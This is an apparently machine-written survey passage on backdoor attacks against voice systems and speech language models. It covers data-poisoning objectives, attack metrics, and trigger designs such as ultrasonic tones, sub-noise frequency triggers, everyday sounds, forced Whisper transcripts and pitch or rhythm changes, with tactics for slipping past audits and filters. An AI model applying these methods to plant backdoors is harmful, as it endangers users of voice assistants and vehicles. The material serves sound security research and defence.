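# Backdoor attacks on voice systems, classified by trigger type, injection stage and attacker knowledge

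## What is a backdoor in a voice system, and how is one measured?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an output the attacker picked in advance, called the payload, whenever the input contains a chosen property, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. For example, a voice assistant with a backdoor might handle commands correctly except when a particular chime plays in the background, when it would treat any sentence as "unlock the door".

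The idea of a backdoor came from outside speech research. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first backdoor planted through training data to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trace the idea to 2013, when Geigel hid a trojan in a neural network. In speech, researchers have built triggers from the words, the voice and the other sounds that reach the microphone.

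### Voice tasks and the path from sound to output

The possible payloads depend on the voice system's task. Keyword spotting picks one command from a short fixed list, so the payload is a wrong command. Speech recognition transcribes whatever someone said, so the payload can be a changed word or a whole invented sentence. Speaker identification decides which of N known people is talking. Speaker verification decides whether the speaker is who they claim to be, and the payload is usually a false "accept".

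*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of identification. A closed-set system always names someone from its list, even when a stranger speaks, while an open-set system can report that the speaker is not on the list. Verification needs an extra step, called enrolment. Developers first train a network on many voices. Each user then enrols by recording a few samples, from which the system makes a template. At login, the system compares new speech with that template. The people who enrol need not appear in the training data, so an attacker who poisons that data may have to attack users whose voices they have never heard.

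Most of these systems share a pipeline. A microphone turns air pressure into a waveform, which is a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples a second, a three-second clip has 48,000 of them. Software then cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, commonly one every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each frame has in each frequency band. The result is a spectrogram with one column per frame, or about 300 for that clip. A neural network condenses the spectrogram, or sometimes the waveform itself, into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The network is trained so that clips that should get the same answer have similar embeddings. The last stage depends on the task. A keyword spotter or speaker identifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score. A verifier measures the similarity between the new embedding and the stored one, and accepts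 if it exceeds a threshold. A speech recogniser keeps a sequence of vectors rather than one and decodes it into text.

Speech language models connect an audio encoder to a large language model. The encoder produces 50 to 100 vectors a second, according to *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025), so three seconds of speech become 150 to 300 vectors, while a transcript might have ten words. A small network between the two parts, called the connector or adapter, shortens the sequence where necessary and maps it into the language model's embedding space, as *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes. The language model then takes the converted audio and a written prompt as input. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues attacked a system of this kind in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), in which a single model could transcribe a clip or identify the speaker's gender, age or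 emotion, depending on the prompt.

An older design, still common, is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a separate language model reads it. Krčo and colleagues point out that the transcript omits who was speaking, so a backdoor in the recogniser can affect the language model only by changing the text. In a joined model, by contrast, a backdoor can change the answer or action directly, and there is no intermediate transcript to inspect.

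### A formal definition

Write $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $D$ for a clean training set of recordings $x$ with correct labels $y$. The attacker takes a subset $S$ of $D$, puts the trigger into each recording with a transformation $T$, and replaces each label with the payload $y_t$. The victim, who knows nothing of this, trains in the usual way, by minimising a loss $L$ that grows as the output departs from the label:

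$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus S} L(f_\theta(x),\,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in S} L(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y_t)\right]$$

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective in nearly this form, and *GDBack* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the poisoned training set this way to attack speaker identification. The victim trains the model in the ordinary way. The altered clips contain different people saying different things but share the trigger, so training can easily reduce the loss on them by relying on it.

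The finished model must meet two conditions:

$$f_{\theta^*}(x) = y \ \text{ without the trigger}, \qquad f_{\theta^*}(T(x)) = y_t \ \text{ with it.}$$

Both conditions are idealisations. Even untampered models make mistakes, so in practice the clean condition means that the model is right about as often as an untampered one, and the triggered condition only has to hold most of the time. Neither condition refers to training data, so they also cover attacks that edit a model's weights directly without poisoning any data.

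Some attacks need a slightly looser definition. The payload can depend on the input. In one experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained a recogniser to transcribe a target speaker faithfully except for inserting or deleting "not", so $y_t$ was a function of the true transcript. In a model with several tasks, the clean condition also covers the tasks the attacker did not target. When Fortier and colleagues backdoored emotion recognition, they required the transcript, gender and age to stay correct even on clips containing the trigger.

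The objective above describes dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes both the recording and its label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the recording and leaves its correct label in place. Kamel and colleagues note that an audit can catch a dirty-label clip because the recording contradicts its label, but a clean-label clip passes the same inspection. NIST says clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because outsiders can often submit data without controlling its labels.

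A backdoor can work without being stealthy. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey mainly of image attacks, distinguishes the risk that the payload appears from the "perceivable risk" that a person or machine spots the poisoned sample. Xiong and colleagues compared seven attacks, and the one that combined raised pitch with an added high tone had the highest success rate in all six of their tests. It also badly degraded the audio. An automatic predictor of listeners' quality ratings rated the triggered speech 1.29 and the originals 4.08, so somebody listening to the training data would probably notice the attack.

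### What separates backdoors from other attacks

Adversarial examples are the attack most similar to backdoors. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model, but searches for a small perturbation of a particular input that makes it fail. This can be as damaging as a backdoor. In work by Kreuk and colleagues that Kamel and colleagues summarise, such perturbations raised a speaker verifier's false positive rate from 4.88% to 94.63%. Adversarial examples exploit a flaw that training left by accident, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the flaw and so knows in advance what will trigger it.

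*ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a public database of spoofed speech, defines a replay attack as recording a genuine login and playing it back to the microphone. The attack works even when the network compares voices correctly, because the recording matches the victim's template and the system cannot tell a live person from a loudspeaker. Replay requires a recording of the victim, whereas a backdoor may let the attacker in with their own voice and a trigger.

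Ordinary data poisoning happens during training but has no trigger. Its crudest form, availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. Kamel and colleagues describe a case in which poisoning 20% of the data cut a live-speech detector's accuracy from 69% to 14%, a drop that a routine accuracy test would reveal at once. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor, by contrast, works even on recordings made after training, provided they contain the trigger.

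Most published backdoor attacks require the attacker to control both training data and test inputs, since someone usually has to play the trigger sound. NIST says backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature with this requirement, but it no longer holds for them in general. Krčo and colleagues used a person's natural voice as the trigger, so the victim activates the backdoor by talking, and the attacker needs no access after training.

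### Four measurements

**Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. For a classifier, the tester should leave out inputs whose correct answer is already the payload. Xiong and colleagues drop the target speaker's own clips, because a model that identifies the target on those clips may simply be right. For transcription, Fortier and colleagues count a success only if the output matches the attacker's phrase exactly. They call the measure "attack effectiveness rate", because ASR also stands for automatic speech recognition. Even a model without a backdoor can score above zero, so the backdoored model's rate should be compared with an unpoisoned model's. In the "not" experiment, the backdoored model scored 35.0% and an unpoisoned recogniser scored 3.4%.

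**False activation rate** is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the payload. Authors report it less consistently and under several names; Krčo and colleagues call it the false positive rate. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses an early, related measure, success "with a wrong key", meaning a trigger similar in kind to the real one but different in detail. Xiong and colleagues in effect ran a wrong-key test on their filter-based trigger. Shifting the filter's centre frequency by 500 Hz in either direction cut success from 98.70% to 1.50% or less.

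The false activation rate can depend heavily on the choice of test recordings. For one small speech language model, Krčo and colleagues measured 0.34% on audiobook readings, 3.8% on celebrity interviews and 26.12% on a third collection, FLEURS. The last figure is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 25.4 points, so the rate also varied widely between runs. A low rate on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a deployed system.

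**Clean performance** is how well the backdoored model does on ordinary inputs. It is measured by accuracy for classifiers and by word error rate for speech recognition, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The result has to be compared with that of an untampered model on the same data. Xiong and colleagues' backdoored model identified speakers correctly 74.24% of the time on VoxCeleb1, a set of interview recordings, only 0.85 percentage points below the clean model's 75.09%.

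A backdoored model can have no false activations and still perform worse on clean speech. One of Krčo and colleagues' backdoored recognisers never produced the payload by mistake on FLEURS, yet its word error rate there nearly doubled, from 6.69% to 13.24%. The training that planted the backdoor caused this loss of accuracy, which users might notice.

**Poisoning rate** is the share of training examples that the attacker altered. Xiong and colleagues used 5% by default. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (2023) tested rates from 0.5% to 2% and found that success rose with the rate and was already promising at 1%. Published rates are not always comparable. Fortier and colleagues select each clip with a probability equal to the stated rate but skip clips already in the target class. For a balanced two-way label such as gender, a stated rate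 of 7.5% would therefore alter only about 3.75% of the clips.

### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a keyword spotter for ten household commands, including "unlock", on 20,000 clips, 2,000 per command. An attacker poisons 1% of the set by adding a faint chime to 200 clips of the other nine commands and relabeling them "unlock". The company then tests the model on 2,000 new clips, 200 per command. Someone who knows the trigger runs additional tests and compares the results with those of a model trained on the original data.

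| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, 2,000 ordinary clips (clean performance) | 1,920 (96.0%) | 1,912 (95.6%) |
| "Unlock", 1,800 clips of other commands with the chime (attack success rate) | 11 (0.6%) | 1,710 (95.0%) |
| "Unlock", the same 1,800 clips without the chime (false activation rate) | 9 (0.5%) | 18 (1.0%) |

The company doesn't know about the chime, so it can run only the ordinary accuracy test. It would see a drop of 0.4 points at most, and probably not even that, because it has no clean model to compare with. The table also shows why the attack success rate excludes the 200 genuine "unlock" clips. Including them would have given the clean model a rate of around 10%, even though it has no backdoor.

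An audit of the training data would have done better, depending on which clips the auditor sampled. A random sample of 100 clips from the whole set has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned clips. But the "unlock" folder now holds 2,200 clips, 200 of them with the wrong word, so a sample of 100 from that folder would almost certainly include several of the 200. With clean-label poisoning, the attacker would have had to alter 200 of the 2,000 real "unlock" clips, and the auditor would have heard the right word in every clip.

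A service running the backdoored model might receive 100,000 utterances a day, hardly any of which contain the chime or a real request to unlock. A false activation rate of 1% would then cause about 1,000 unwanted unlocks a day, roughly 500 of which the clean model would also have caused. If the utterances come from 5,000 households making 20 requests each, and errors are independent, about 18% of households would get at least one unwanted unlock each day. If the attacker plays the chime ten times and succeeds nine or ten times, over 99% of the wrong unlocks would be accidental. Complaints about these accidents could prompt an investigation, but the investigator would have to find about ten deliberate unlocks among a thousand that look like ordinary recognition errors.

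The 1% estimate is rough. Eighteen events in 1,800 clips are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 1.6%, or 600 to 1,600 unlocks a day. Even a count of zero would not rule out frequent unlocks at this scale. *BadMoE* (2025), which concerns text models, reports no false activations in 2,464 trigger-free inputs for two models and one for a third. Zero in 2,464 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12%, or about 120 unlocks a day for this service.

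### Three dimensions of classification

Attacks on voice systems differ in what the trigger is, when the attacker plants the backdoor, and what the attacker must know and control. *Backdoor Attacks against Voice Recognition Systems* (Yan, Lan and Yan, 2023) uses a different taxonomy, and *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into additive, transformation-based and semantic ones. An acoustic trigger is in the sound itself and does not depend on the words or the speaker; a linguistic trigger is in what someone says, such as a word, phrase, language or pattern of speech sounds; a speaker-based trigger is in who speaks or how they produce their voice, including timbre, emotion and accent. The attacker can inject the backdoor into the training data by altering examples before training, into the model by changing its weights or structure, or at enrolment by interfering when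 a speaker recognition system records a user and stores the template. A white-box attacker knows the target model fully, a grey-box attacker partially and a black-box attacker not at all, although authors apply these labels inconsistently. Control is separate from knowledge and covers what the attacker can change, such as recordings, labels, the training process or the audio that reaches the finished system.

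## How does a sound added to speech act as a trigger?

The simplest acoustic trigger is a recording that the attacker mixes into speech. If $x$ is the speech as a list of samples and $\delta$ is the trigger, the mixture is

$$x'[n] = x[n] + \alpha\,\delta[n-p].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the trigger's volume, and the trigger starts at sample $p$. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, call $\alpha$ the blend ratio and start the trigger at the beginning of every clip, so $p = 0$.

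Because the poisoned clips share the trigger while their speech varies, a model learns the trigger quickly. A one-layer model shows how strong this effect can be. Its score for the payload class is a weighted sum of the samples in the clip, and early in training each step moves the weights towards the sum of the clips that carry the payload label. The $N$ poisoned clips contribute

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i + \alpha\delta) = N\alpha\delta + \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i.$$

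Across $N$ poisoned clips, the trigger adds up $N$ times. The speech partly cancels because its waveform at any given instant is positive in some clips and negative in others, so its sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. With 80 poisoned clips, the trigger grows 80-fold and the speech about ninefold, so a trigger with a ninth of the speech's amplitude affects the weights about as much as the speech does. The clean clips don't contain the trigger, so nothing in training teaches the model to ignore it. This is only a sketch, since real networks have many layers and usually take spectrograms as input, but it helps explain why some of the attacks below need so few clips.

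The usual measure of how loud one sound is relative to another is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},$$

where $P$ is average power. Researchers don't agree on which sound is the signal. If it is the speech, and the trigger is the noise, a high ratio means a quiet trigger. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, instead divide the trigger's power by that of the background noise in the room, so a ratio of −10 dB means that the trigger has a tenth of the noise's power. Models can learn quite faint triggers. When Xin and colleagues used the sound of rain at a blend ratio of 0.1, which lowers its level by 20 dB, the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time.

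### Ultrasonic tones

Humans can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, so an attacker can make a trigger inaudible by using a higher frequency. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2022) added a 21 kHz tone to clips from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second spoken words, and relabelled them "on" or "off". They trained three keyword spotters on the resulting data: two convolutional networks and a recurrent network (an LSTM) with an attention layer.

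The convolutional networks needed very few poisoned clips. In the 30-word version, 20 clips out of about 37,000 were enough for a high attack success rate if the tone lasted a quarter of a second or more. A 20-millisecond tone needed about 200 clips to reach nearly 100%. The smaller network's clean performance hardly changed, going from 87.58% to 87.47% with 80 poisoned clips. The larger one lost more, from 95.14% to 93.52%, though its backdoored versions varied by several points.

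The attack's success rate rose roughly in line with the tone's duration, which Koffas and colleagues attribute to the number of frames that a longer tone affects. The position of a long tone made little difference to the convolutional networks. A short tone worked worst on the smaller network when it was in the middle of the clip, where it overlapped with the word, and much better when the researchers cut it into five pieces and spread them over the one-second clip. The LSTM was more resistant, and its attention layer gave no special weight to a 20-millisecond tone even after training on 200 poisoned clips.

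The dataset made the trigger easier for the model to detect than it would be in practice. A recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so Speech Commands, which is sampled at 16 kHz, contains nothing above 8 kHz. Koffas and colleagues had to convert the clips to 44.1 kHz before they could add the tone. Conversion creates no new high-frequency sound, so the band around 21 kHz was empty in every clean clip, and the model had no other sound there to separate from the trigger.

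This limit on frequency also defeats the attack in many deployed systems. A recogniser that works at 16 kHz normally uses a low-pass filter to remove everything above 8 kHz before the audio reaches the model. Xin and colleagues tried a 21 kHz trigger on Speech Commands without raising the sampling rate, and it succeeded only 14.58% of the time against a convolutional network and 2.45% against an LSTM. (They give two different rates for the dataset, but the 16 kHz in their discussion of the results is its usual rate and would explain the failure.) Some public speech-to-text services accept higher rates, so the attack isn't purely hypothetical.

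The access an attacker needs also depends on the sampling rate of the victim's recordings. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *FlowMur* that an ultrasonic attacker has to modify the entire training set. This is true if the recordings have a low rate, as Koffas and colleagues acknowledge, but if the rate is already high, the attacker only has to contribute a few poisoned recordings.

Koffas and colleagues also tried the attack over the air, using an Android phone that ran the smaller network and a one-second tone. In a silent room, home cinema speakers activated the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to a metre away. A laptop's speakers worked well only right next to the phone. When somebody spoke one of the other nine commands at the same time, the tone was too weak to activate the backdoor. In this trial, the attack could therefore produce a command from silence but couldn't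 turn one spoken command into another.

An attacker can get around the sampling limit by exploiting how microphones respond to ultrasound. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta, 2024) summarises one such attack, published by Zheng and colleagues in 2023. The attacker plays an ultrasonic signal, which the microphone converts into lower frequencies, and poisons the training data with the converted sound. A low-pass filter applied after the microphone cannot remove the signal, because the microphone has already converted it. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks of this type need an ultrasonic loudspeaker and work only over short distances.

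### Sounds quieter than the room

Zhang and colleagues kept the trigger between 0 and 8 kHz, where ordinary loudspeakers work, and hid it by making it weaker than the background noise. A random sound that faint may be hard for a model to learn, so they looked for one that models are unusually sensitive to. They treated the spectrogram as a picture and split it into simple wave patterns with a Fourier transform. Then they disturbed one pattern at a time in a clean model's input and recorded how much the output changed. They built the trigger from the 5% of patterns that changed the output most.

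The attack still worked when the clean model and the victim's model had different architectures. It succeeded at least 93.09% of the time in keyword spotting and at least 82.19% of the time in speaker identification.

With digital files and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 98.22% to 99.93% of the time across six models and three datasets. Word recognition was tested on Speech Commands and AudioMNIST (spoken digits), and speaker recognition on AudioMNIST and VCTK (read sentences). Accuracy on clean clips fell by at most 1.48 percentage points. The trigger was at least 10.6 dB below the noise, so it had less than a tenth of the noise's power.

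When a trigger is played in a room, echoes and distance distort it before it reaches the microphone, so the model receives a different sound from the one it learned. Zhang and colleagues tried to prepare the model for this by simulating the echoes of many rooms and applying them to the trigger during training. They tested one convolutional keyword spotter at distances of one to two metres.

| Over-the-air test | Success without simulated rooms | Success with simulated rooms |
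|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data only, recording of speech and trigger together | 41.0–49.5% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Poisoned data only, trigger played while a person speaks | 35.0–41.0% | 65.5–72.0% |
| Attacker controls training, recording of speech and trigger together | 63.0–75.5% | 84.0–93.0% |
| Attacker controls training, trigger played while a person speaks | 40.5–44.0% | 73.0–76.0% |

The same model had a digital success rate of 99.67% under data poisoning, so its success rate was around 30 points lower on live speech, even with simulated rooms. The live figures are more relevant for keyword spotting because an attacker who can play a whole recording through a loudspeaker could just play the command they want, although it would be audible as a command. The live test was small, with three speakers in one office, but louder surroundings didn't change the result much. With 55 dB of white noise,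 the version in which the attacker controls training still succeeded 63% to 67% of the time.

It is less certain that nobody could hear the trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured inaudibility by the signal-to-noise ratio, but people can sometimes hear a narrow tone whose total power is well below that of the surrounding noise, because the noise spreads its power over many frequencies. Their design aims to keep the trigger below the noise at each frequency, which should help. In a comparison with earlier audible triggers, though, they report a ratio of only −3.54 dB for the data-poisoning version, meaning the trigger had a little under half the noise's power. A listening test would be better evidence than these power comparisons.

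This kind of trigger is much harder to filter out than ultrasound because it shares its frequencies with speech. Reducing the audio to 8 bits per sample left the attack's success rate at 98.07% on AudioMNIST, and smoothing it with a median filter left the rate at 96.75% or higher.

### Short sounds effective at any position

The starting point $p$ in the additive formula is hard to control outside the laboratory because an attacker can't know when a person will start talking. If the trigger always starts at the same point in the poisoned clips, the model may learn that position as well as the sound. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack's success rate dropped significantly when the trigger's position at test time differed from its position in training. Varying the position during training makes the trigger harder to learn because, as the one-layer sketch shows, shifted copies of a waveform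 don't line up and partly cancel, just as the speech does.

In 2022, Shi and colleagues published what Lan and colleagues call the first dynamic audio backdoor attack, meaning that the trigger works wherever it falls in the clip. Shi and colleagues inserted the trigger at random positions during training, so that the model had to recognise the sound itself. They also adjusted the trigger's waveform and the model's weights together, which matches the two much more closely than training the model on a sound chosen in advance. They shaped the trigger to imitate real sounds so that it would not sound like noise. Bartolini and colleagues mention footsteps and engines as examples.

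This makes the attack practical against live speech, but the attacker must control the training process as well as the data. Such an attacker is more like a malicious training service than a stranger who uploads a few bad recordings. The trigger is also audible, and the attacker has to play it while the victim is speaking, although a single footstep is unlikely to bother anyone.

Zhang and colleagues played a supposedly inaudible trigger in a continuous loop, so that some part of it overlaps with the victim's speech. During poisoning, they rotated the trigger by a random amount for each clip, which taught the model to respond to the loop from any starting point. The attacker only needs to poison the training data to implant this backdoor. FlowMur, an attack by Lan and colleagues, also allows for different trigger positions. It optimises the trigger over many of them, using a surrogate model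 in place of the victim's.

### Everyday sounds

A trigger can be audible if nobody has a reason to notice it. Xin and colleagues used rain, a whistle and a bird call as triggers, and compared them with random noise and ultrasound in the same set-up. The task was to recognise ten words from the Speech Commands dataset. They poisoned 5% of the clips, and each trigger was as long as the clip.

| Trigger | Convolutional network: attack success | Convolutional network: clean accuracy | LSTM: attack success | LSTM: clean accuracy |
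|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned model) | – | 92.82% | – | 92.94% |
| Random noise | 100.00% | 92.68% | 99.98% | 89.98% |
| Ultrasound, 21 kHz | 14.58% | 90.88% | 2.45% | 89.54% |
| Rain | 99.22% | 92.24% | 97.74% | 90.78% |
| Whistle | 99.94% | 93.02% | 99.97% | 92.42% |
| Bird call | 99.38% | 92.95% | 96.13% | 91.18% |

Everyday sounds therefore reduced the attack's success rate by at most four percentage points compared with noise, which a listener would find much stranger. The three sounds also worked on a task without speech, identifying food from the sound of someone chewing it, with success rates from 96.78% to 99.79%. With rain as the trigger on the word task, a poisoning rate of 2% was enough for more than 90% success, and so was a trigger lasting a tenth of a second.

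Most of these experiments changed the labels of the poisoned clips. Xin and colleagues also ran a clean-label version, which succeeded more than 90% of the time on the convolutional network at a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 1,000 clips. A clean-label attacker can alter only clips of the target word, here "stop", and the dataset averages roughly 2,240 clips per word, so the attacker would have to add rain to nearly half of them. An auditor who listened to a handful of those clips might well notice the rain.

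An everyday sound is attractive as a trigger mainly because the attacker doesn't have to be there to play it. *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) builds an attack around this idea. According to Lan and colleagues, its central component is a method for choosing the ambient sound most likely to occur near the target system, so nobody has to plant a loudspeaker. *VSVC* (2022) mentions music as one such sound. However, the attacker gives up control over timing, and Lan and colleagues point out that the backdoor might stay inactive for a long time. They also note that the attack assumes a powerful adversary when the backdoor is inserted, so it saves the attacker effort only after that.

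Xin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a common sound activates the backdoor more often but makes discovery more likely, while a rare one like thunder does the reverse. In the invented household service from earlier, which handles 100,000 utterances a day, rain alone would cause 1,900 unwanted unlocks a day if it were audible behind 2% of utterances and the backdoor succeeded 95% of the time. These unlocks don't count as false activations because the trigger is present, so a backdoor with a false activation rate of zero could still cause all of them. They would also cluster on rainy days, which gives an investigator a better lead than scattered errors would. Rain is probably a poor trigger for an attacker who wants to get through one particular door, but accidental activations help an attacker who wants disruption, because the owner sees apparent malfunctions and nobody nearby is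 doing anything suspicious.

All of this assumes that real rain activates the backdoor about as well as the attacker's recording of it does. A model trained on a single recording might learn details that other rain lacks. In one physical experiment, Xin and colleagues recorded people talking while cicadas sang and used the recordings as poisoned clips. They report that the success rate stayed high, but cicadas make a loud and very regular sound, so the result may not hold for rain or traffic.

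### Whole sentences from Whisper

The attacks above make a classifier choose the wrong label, but Bartolini and colleagues made a speech recogniser write sentences that nobody had spoken. They attacked the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper, which they fine-tuned for an imagined robotic vehicle in a laboratory. Seven people each recorded 100 instructions, and copies with background noise brought the training set to 1,700 clips. The triggers were sounds one might hear around such a vehicle: a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and two lengths of a forklift's reversing alarm.

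One attack joined the trigger sound to the beginning or end of the speech clip, rather than mixing it into the speech, and added the payload, such as "Move forward and stop", to the transcript. Each trigger came from 8 to 12 recordings, so the model should learn the type of sound more than any one waveform.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 85 clips, all the sounds reached an average success rate of around 90% when they came before or after speech. Most did about as well without speech, but the hydraulic lift barely reached 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect it was too similar to the industrial background noise they had included in training with an empty transcript. Longer payloads such as "Move forward and stop" were not consistently harder to plant than short ones such as "Reboot". Word error rate on clean speech started at about 1% and changed by less than half a percentage point.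 The 70 test clips came from the same set of 700 recordings, so they give little evidence of how the model would do with other speakers or sentences.

The researchers then tried to remove the triggers with voice activity detection, which separates speech from other audio. They used Silero VAD, which splits audio into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores each one by how likely it is to contain speech. The defence deletes the low-scoring chunks and passes the rest to Whisper. Turning the volume down before scoring helped because it lowered the scores of non-speech chunks but left those of speech chunks about the same.

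Against models with a 2% poisoning rate, the defence nearly eliminated the finger-snap and hydraulic-lift triggers. A car horn directly after speech was the hardest to remove, with attack success falling only from about 90% to about 60%. Bartolini and colleagues give a plausible explanation: the detector takes earlier chunks of audio into account, so after a long sentence it may still classify part of the horn as speech and let it through. Triggers over unintelligible background talk were also difficult to remove.

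The defence sometimes deletes real speech. The researchers' preferred setting raised the word error rate from 1% to 4%, and the most aggressive filtering raised it to as much as 9.5%. That might be acceptable in a vehicle, where an attack could injure someone, but annoying in a dictation program. The defence added little delay, as processing took less time than the audio lasted.

This result probably doesn't extend to triggers that overlap with speech. A detector can delete a horn that sounds before or after the speech, but if the sound of rain continues throughout a sentence, every chunk that contains speech also contains the trigger. Added sounds also work as triggers outside conventional recognisers. Researchers have used typewriter clicks in speech language models and noise in audio language models.

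### Audibility, range and filtering

An inaudible trigger is most useful to an attacker who has to play it near the victim, but that is also where inaudibility most reduces the attack's success rate. The ultrasonic tone failed as soon as anybody spoke. The quiet trigger of Zhang and colleagues did much better against live speech, but it still failed in about a quarter to a third of attempts, and each time the system carried out the command normally. These failures matter a lot to an attacker who needs to block a particular command at a particular moment, though they may not matter to one who can keep trying all day without being heard.

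Ordinary surroundings could plausibly set off a backdoor, since louder everyday sounds should remain detectable more easily when played in a room. The idea is popular, but the evidence for it is limited because most published tests mixed the sounds in by computer. Bartolini and colleagues tested only digital files and list physical tests as future work. They describe the experiments of Liu and colleagues as simulated. The remaining evidence comes from the cicada trigger.

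A defender can more easily remove a trigger that doesn't overlap with speech. A low-pass filter removes a tone at 21 kHz with almost no effect on a speech recogniser's accuracy, since the words are intelligible without those frequencies. Deleting a sound that comes before or after the speech reduces accuracy somewhat. When a trigger shares both the time and the frequencies of the speech, the defender has no obvious part of the signal to cut.

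Testers can guess everyday triggers, a weakness the quieter ones lack. When a tester mixes rain, horns, birdsong and music into ordinary test clips, a healthy model should make more mistakes, spread over many different words. If one sound makes the model label almost every clip as the same word, something is wrong with the model.

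## How can altered speech or a room's acoustics act as a trigger?

An attacker can use raised pitch, a change of speed or the echo of a particular room as a trigger, because a model can learn to recognise how each alters speech. *Going In Style* (Koffas, Pajola and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trigger as a quality of the recording itself rather than something added to it. An added sound turns each clip $x_i$ into $x_i + \delta$, so subtracting the original from the poisoned clip always leaves $\delta$. A transformation $S$ turns the clip into $S(x_i)$, and the difference $S(x_i) - x_i$ varies from clip to clip. A defender who searches the poisoned clips for a shared sound may therefore find nothing, and often has no separate sound to remove.

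It may seem odd that a model can learn a trigger with no fixed waveform. The one-layer sketch fails here, because nothing in the raw samples adds up across clips. But most voice models work with the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Suppose the transformation is a filter that multiplies the energy at frequency $f$ by $G(f)$. If clip $i$ has energy $E_i(f)$, then

$$\log\big(G(f)\,E_i(f)\big) = \log G(f) + \log E_i(f).$$

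The filter adds the same $\log G(f)$ to every clip, so its effect on the model's input is much like that of an added sound. Changes in pitch and speed shift properties that a network can detect, such as vowel duration, though they don't reduce to a constant like this.

Unlike a 21 kHz tone, a transformation used as a trigger may already be present in clean recordings. Koffas and colleagues chose effects that were unlikely to occur in their dataset, because a model would learn to ignore a trigger that also appeared in clean clips. They give the example of low-frequency tunes, which might occur in many classes of the training data.

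### Raised pitch and a hidden tone

In *PBSM*, short for "pitch boosting and sound masking", Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked keyword spotting with a two-part trigger. They first raised the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by $2^{5/12}$, or about 1.33. They then inserted a very short, high tone next to the loudest stretch of the clip. The speech should hide the tone, because a loud sound makes a quieter one harder to hear, an effect called masking. The tone's position varies between clips because the loudest stretch falls at a different point in each.

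The short tone and the raised pitch suit different networks. At poisoning rates below 1%, the tone alone worked well on a convolutional network but was almost useless against one with an LSTM layer. Raised pitch did better on the LSTM, probably because it affects the whole clip. A later study, *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, measured how much each part contributes. It used ten words from Speech Commands, a poisoning rate of 1% and four networks: an LSTM, a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a transformer (KWT) and a network that reads the waveform directly (EAT).

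| Trigger | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch raised by 1 semitone | 5.13% | 33.61% | 38.17% | 37.91% |
| Pitch raised by 3 semitones | 70.61% | 69.70% | 79.08% | 46.17% |
| Pitch raised by 5 semitones | 80.74% | 85.65% | 82.13% | 73.09% |
| Pitch raised by 7 semitones | 86.09% | 89.35% | 83.19% | 81.61% |
| 5 semitones plus the tone | 92.11% | 95.78% | 94.39% | 90.13% |

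People's voices already differ by far more than one semitone, which probably explains why the smallest shift worked so badly.

A defender could filter out the tone but not the raised pitch. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on the full trigger and tested it on clips without the tone, the attack still succeeded 65.04% of the time. The rate was 85.65% for a model trained on pitch alone, so the first model relied partly on the tone.

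The attack was less successful with clean labels, averaging 81% at a poisoning rate of 9%. If that 9% is a share of the whole dataset, as elsewhere in the paper, the attacker would have to alter about nine-tenths of the target word's clips. Success was also lower, averaging 53%, when the researchers played the clips through computer speakers to a phone half a metre away. They suspect that the phone recorded high-pitched sounds poorly.

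### Stretched and squeezed speech

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, changed the rhythm of speech but kept its pitch. Their method, RSRT, finds the part of the spectrogram that contains speech, then stretches it by repeating randomly chosen frames or squeezes it by merging neighbouring frames at regular intervals. A neural vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into sound, produces the new waveform, and RSRT adds silence to restore the clip's original length.

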